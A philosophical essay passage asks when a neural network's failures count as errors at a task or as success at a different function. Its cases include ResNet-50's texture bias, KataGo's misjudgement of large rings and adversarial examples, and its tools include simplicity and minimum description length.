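The suggestion about correction should count only feedback from a system that the network already belongs to, as when a sorting machine sends jammed blocks back to be relabelled and uses them for training. If any possible feedback counted, either task could be the ideal. Further training on mismatched pictures would move the shape-and-colour network towards shape if the labels followed shape, but it would keep relying on colour if they followed colour.

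Of these considerations, Geiger and colleagues develop prediction the most. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we often want to know how it will behave after more training, and most tasks are too open-ended for anyone to list every case. An algorithm adjusted to fit past behaviour is little help in predicting what the system will do in new cases or after more training. Curtis-Trudel makes a similar point about a robot that finds its way through an obstacle course. Whatever path the robot takes, some path-finding algorithm would have produced it, so fitting one afterwards is trivial.

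But prediction doesn't always favour M. A frozen network repeats its mistakes, so if M\* differs from M only on inputs where someone has seen the network fail, M\* will correctly predict what the network does on those inputs next time, and M will not. M\* does worse when the failure was temporary, like a tired person's mistake, or when we want to predict something other than this frozen network, such as a second network from the same training procedure, which may well make a different mistake.

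There may also be a third description that is better than both. The small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task agrees with M when its inputs are all 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), neither pair matches, so the right answer is "alike", but the network answers "not alike". Someone who had seen only this mistake could write an M\* with one exception, but that M\* would be wrong about (1, 0, 0.004, 0), where the network makes the same mistake.

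The network's formula implies that it answers "not alike" exactly when the difference within one pair is more than 199 times the difference within the other. The ratio is 1,000 in the first example and 250 in the second. For (1, 0, 0.01, 0) the ratio is 100, so the rule predicts "alike", which is correct and is what the network answers. It is therefore more accurate to say that the network compares the sizes of two differences than that it checks for matches and gets certain fractions wrong. M\* looked gerrymandered because it included one failure without the rule that explains it.

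### Does the simpler description win?

Many people's first reaction to quus is that plus is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of this view, arguing that quus is a less natural thing to mean because "quadding" requires a switch when the numbers get large, while adding continues in the same way. A standard objection is that people know directly what they mean by "+", without working out which hypothesis best explains their past answers. This objection has little force against using simplicity to describe an image classifier or a Go program, since neither has such self-knowledge to explain.

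Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, makes the idea precise for physical systems. An interpretation consists of one function that maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and another that maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. If a counterfactual is true of the machine, the corresponding counterfactual must be true of the system. The best interpretation that passes this test is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

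This counts against the roundabout procedure for the shape-and-colour network, whose mapping needs an extra multiplication that plain colour reading does not. It should also count against the elaborate alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network. However, Millhouse compares the complexity of mappings, not of tasks, and only after the counterfactuals have come out right. If squares have to count as squares, the shape task fails on the green square and is ruled out before simplicity is compared. So we can use the criterion to choose between procedures for the function a network computes, but it can't by itself justify saying that a network carries out a task with errors.

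To choose between descriptions of what a network does, we have to trade simplicity against fit. One way, which statisticians call minimum description length, is to add the length of each rule to the length of a list of its exceptions and choose the rule with the smallest total. Suppose we test the shape-and-colour network on 1,000 bright pictures, ten of them mismatched. The rule "It reports shape" needs a list of ten exceptions. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten pictures out of 1,000, so the list takes about 78 binary digits. The rule "It reports colour" is about as short and needs no list, so its total is about 78 digits smaller and we choose it.

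Suppose that a shape-reading network gets ten pictures wrong because of random faults in a chip. No short rule picks out those ten, so an M\* that builds the errors into the algorithm is as long as M plus a list of them. The natural description is therefore M with ten errors.

The method is limited because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for quus, plus would take longer to write. Switching between any two given languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long programs but can change which of two rules as short as plus and quus has the shorter one. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so in practice people compare the shortest descriptions they have thought of.

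### A classifier, a Go program and a tired player

These considerations suggest four tests: whether the failures are scattered or follow another rule, whether more computation or feedback corrects them, whether one cause explains both the successes and the failures, and which description predicts better. The table applies the tests to ResNet-50, which classified images mostly by texture, to KataGo, and to an imaginary Go player who counts liberties well but late in a long game overlooks that a group has only one left.

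| | ResNet-50 | KataGo | Tired player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do failures follow another rule? | mostly | in part | no |
| Does more computation or feedback correct them? | only extensive retraining | often, not reliably | usually at once |
| Does one cause explain successes and failures? | yes | perhaps, for rings | no |
| Best short description | goes by texture | plays Go very well but misjudges rings | can count but sometimes slips |

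The player is the clearest case of error. Fatigue explains the blunder but not the thousands of correct counts before it. If someone points at the group, or the player looks again, they see the mistake using an ability they already had. A rule that included the blunder would mispredict how the player counts in the next game.

ResNet-50 is at the other end. When shape and texture conflicted, its sensitivity to texture decided most of its answers, and that same sensitivity explains its success on ordinary photographs. Running it again gives the same answer. Retraining changes a network just as a lesson changes a player's brain, so the difference between the two cases is how much has to change. Even with a new last layer, ResNet-50 still went mostly by texture, and changing that required training the whole network on repainted pictures.

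The Waterbirds classifier also relied on a shortcut, but replacing its last layer corrected most of its mistakes on mismatched pictures. Its earlier layers therefore already provided most of what it needed. By the test of correction, it is closer to the tired player than ResNet-50 is.

KataGo is harder to classify because it combines a network with a search that follows the real rules of Go, including captures. ResNet-50 has nothing comparable to this search. A longer search can correct the network's misjudgement of a ring, and often does, which is a good reason to describe the whole program as playing Go with errors. However, some of its errors persisted even in the longest searches.

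The evidence about the ring error itself points the other way. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu, KataGo's creator, reports that the misjudgement appears whether a ring's liberties lie mostly outside it or between it and the stones it surrounds. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are extremely common in training. The original poster doubts that rings fully explain the error, since KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replies that this supports his explanation, because those problems contain no large ring.

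If Wu is right that the network passes running totals from stone to stone, "it adds up whatever totals arrive" describes that part of the network better than "it counts liberties, with errors". From the first description we can predict that the count for a ring of stones will keep rising with every round of passing, but from the second only that something may go wrong. KataGo could therefore lose at Go because one of its parts correctly does a slightly different job. The later attack on a transformer version makes Wu's mechanism less certain, but doesn't weaken the general point that a part and the whole can deserve different descriptions.

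In the same comments, a member of the team that found the attack mentions other, older weaknesses of Go programs, including misreading ladders (long zigzag chases across the board) and mishandling a complicated opening sequence known as the Flying Dagger. Programmers have since dealt with both. The post raises two possibilities. KataGo may nearly have the concepts of liberties and living groups, apart from a bug or two, or it may have so many faults that a new adversary could always find another. The later attacks on repaired versions seem to fit the second possibility better. Having many unrelated faults would be worse for anyone who relies on the program, but it would also strengthen the case for calling its losses errors at Go, because no single alternative task would fit them all.

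The tests can conflict, as they do for Smith, who never carries. Smith's failures follow a rule, one habit explains the right and wrong answers, and "adds without carrying" predicts 28 exactly. By these three tests, Smith succeeds at a different function. But if a teacher explains carrying, Smith will probably accept that 28 was wrong all along, which would be evidence that Smith was trying to do ordinary addition. The three tests concern the function Smith computes, which can differ without contradiction from the one Smith is trying to compute. For ResNet-50, only its makers and users can specify the intended function.

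### When an apparent error tracks something real

Someone could reject this comparison because it takes the human answer as the standard. Buckner (2020) gives the best reasons for hesitating, in a discussion of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures that make networks give strange answers. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that some of these answers depend on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. In a study by Zhou and Firestone, people did much better than chance at guessing which labels a computer had given to adversarial pictures. One explanation is that the networks label a picture by what it looks *like*, as a cloud can look like a dog, because nobody trained them to distinguish this from what the picture seems to show. On this view, the answers are correct for the task the network learned, and people have misunderstood what that task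 is.

Buckner doesn't conclude that the networks are right, because some of the patterns may be artefacts, which are regular effects of how an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to drop in pitch. A listener would be wrong to conclude that the horn itself has changed, but a weather forecaster can use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

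Another example is approximating a signal by a sum of smooth waves. The sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Whether it counts as an error depends on how it is used. It could be useful for timing a heartbeat but dangerous for setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

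This is a strong objection to calling ResNet-50's answers errors in themselves. If a user wants to sort materials by their surface, "elephant" is a reasonable answer for a cat with elephant skin. For some tasks, the human standard may also be the worse one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beat the best existing methods on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that such programs succeed by using patterns too complex for people to grasp. If so, an answer that looks odd to a biologist may be right, and checking it against intuition would be a mistake.

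The objection leaves open which purpose applies, but it doesn't make every failure a success at a different task. Once someone has settled the purpose, we can still ask whether the network's answers serve it. In Go, the rules settle most of this. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, they come off the board, and no hidden pattern in the position makes that a good result for a player trying to win.

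To tell real patterns from artefacts, Buckner suggests analysing the same data with many different methods, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to come from any one of them. This works only if the methods don't share whatever produces the artefact. When Wu gave positions with large rings to three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, they all made the same bad misjudgement as KataGo, that the rings were safe. But all three, like KataGo, used convolutional networks and had learned by self-play.
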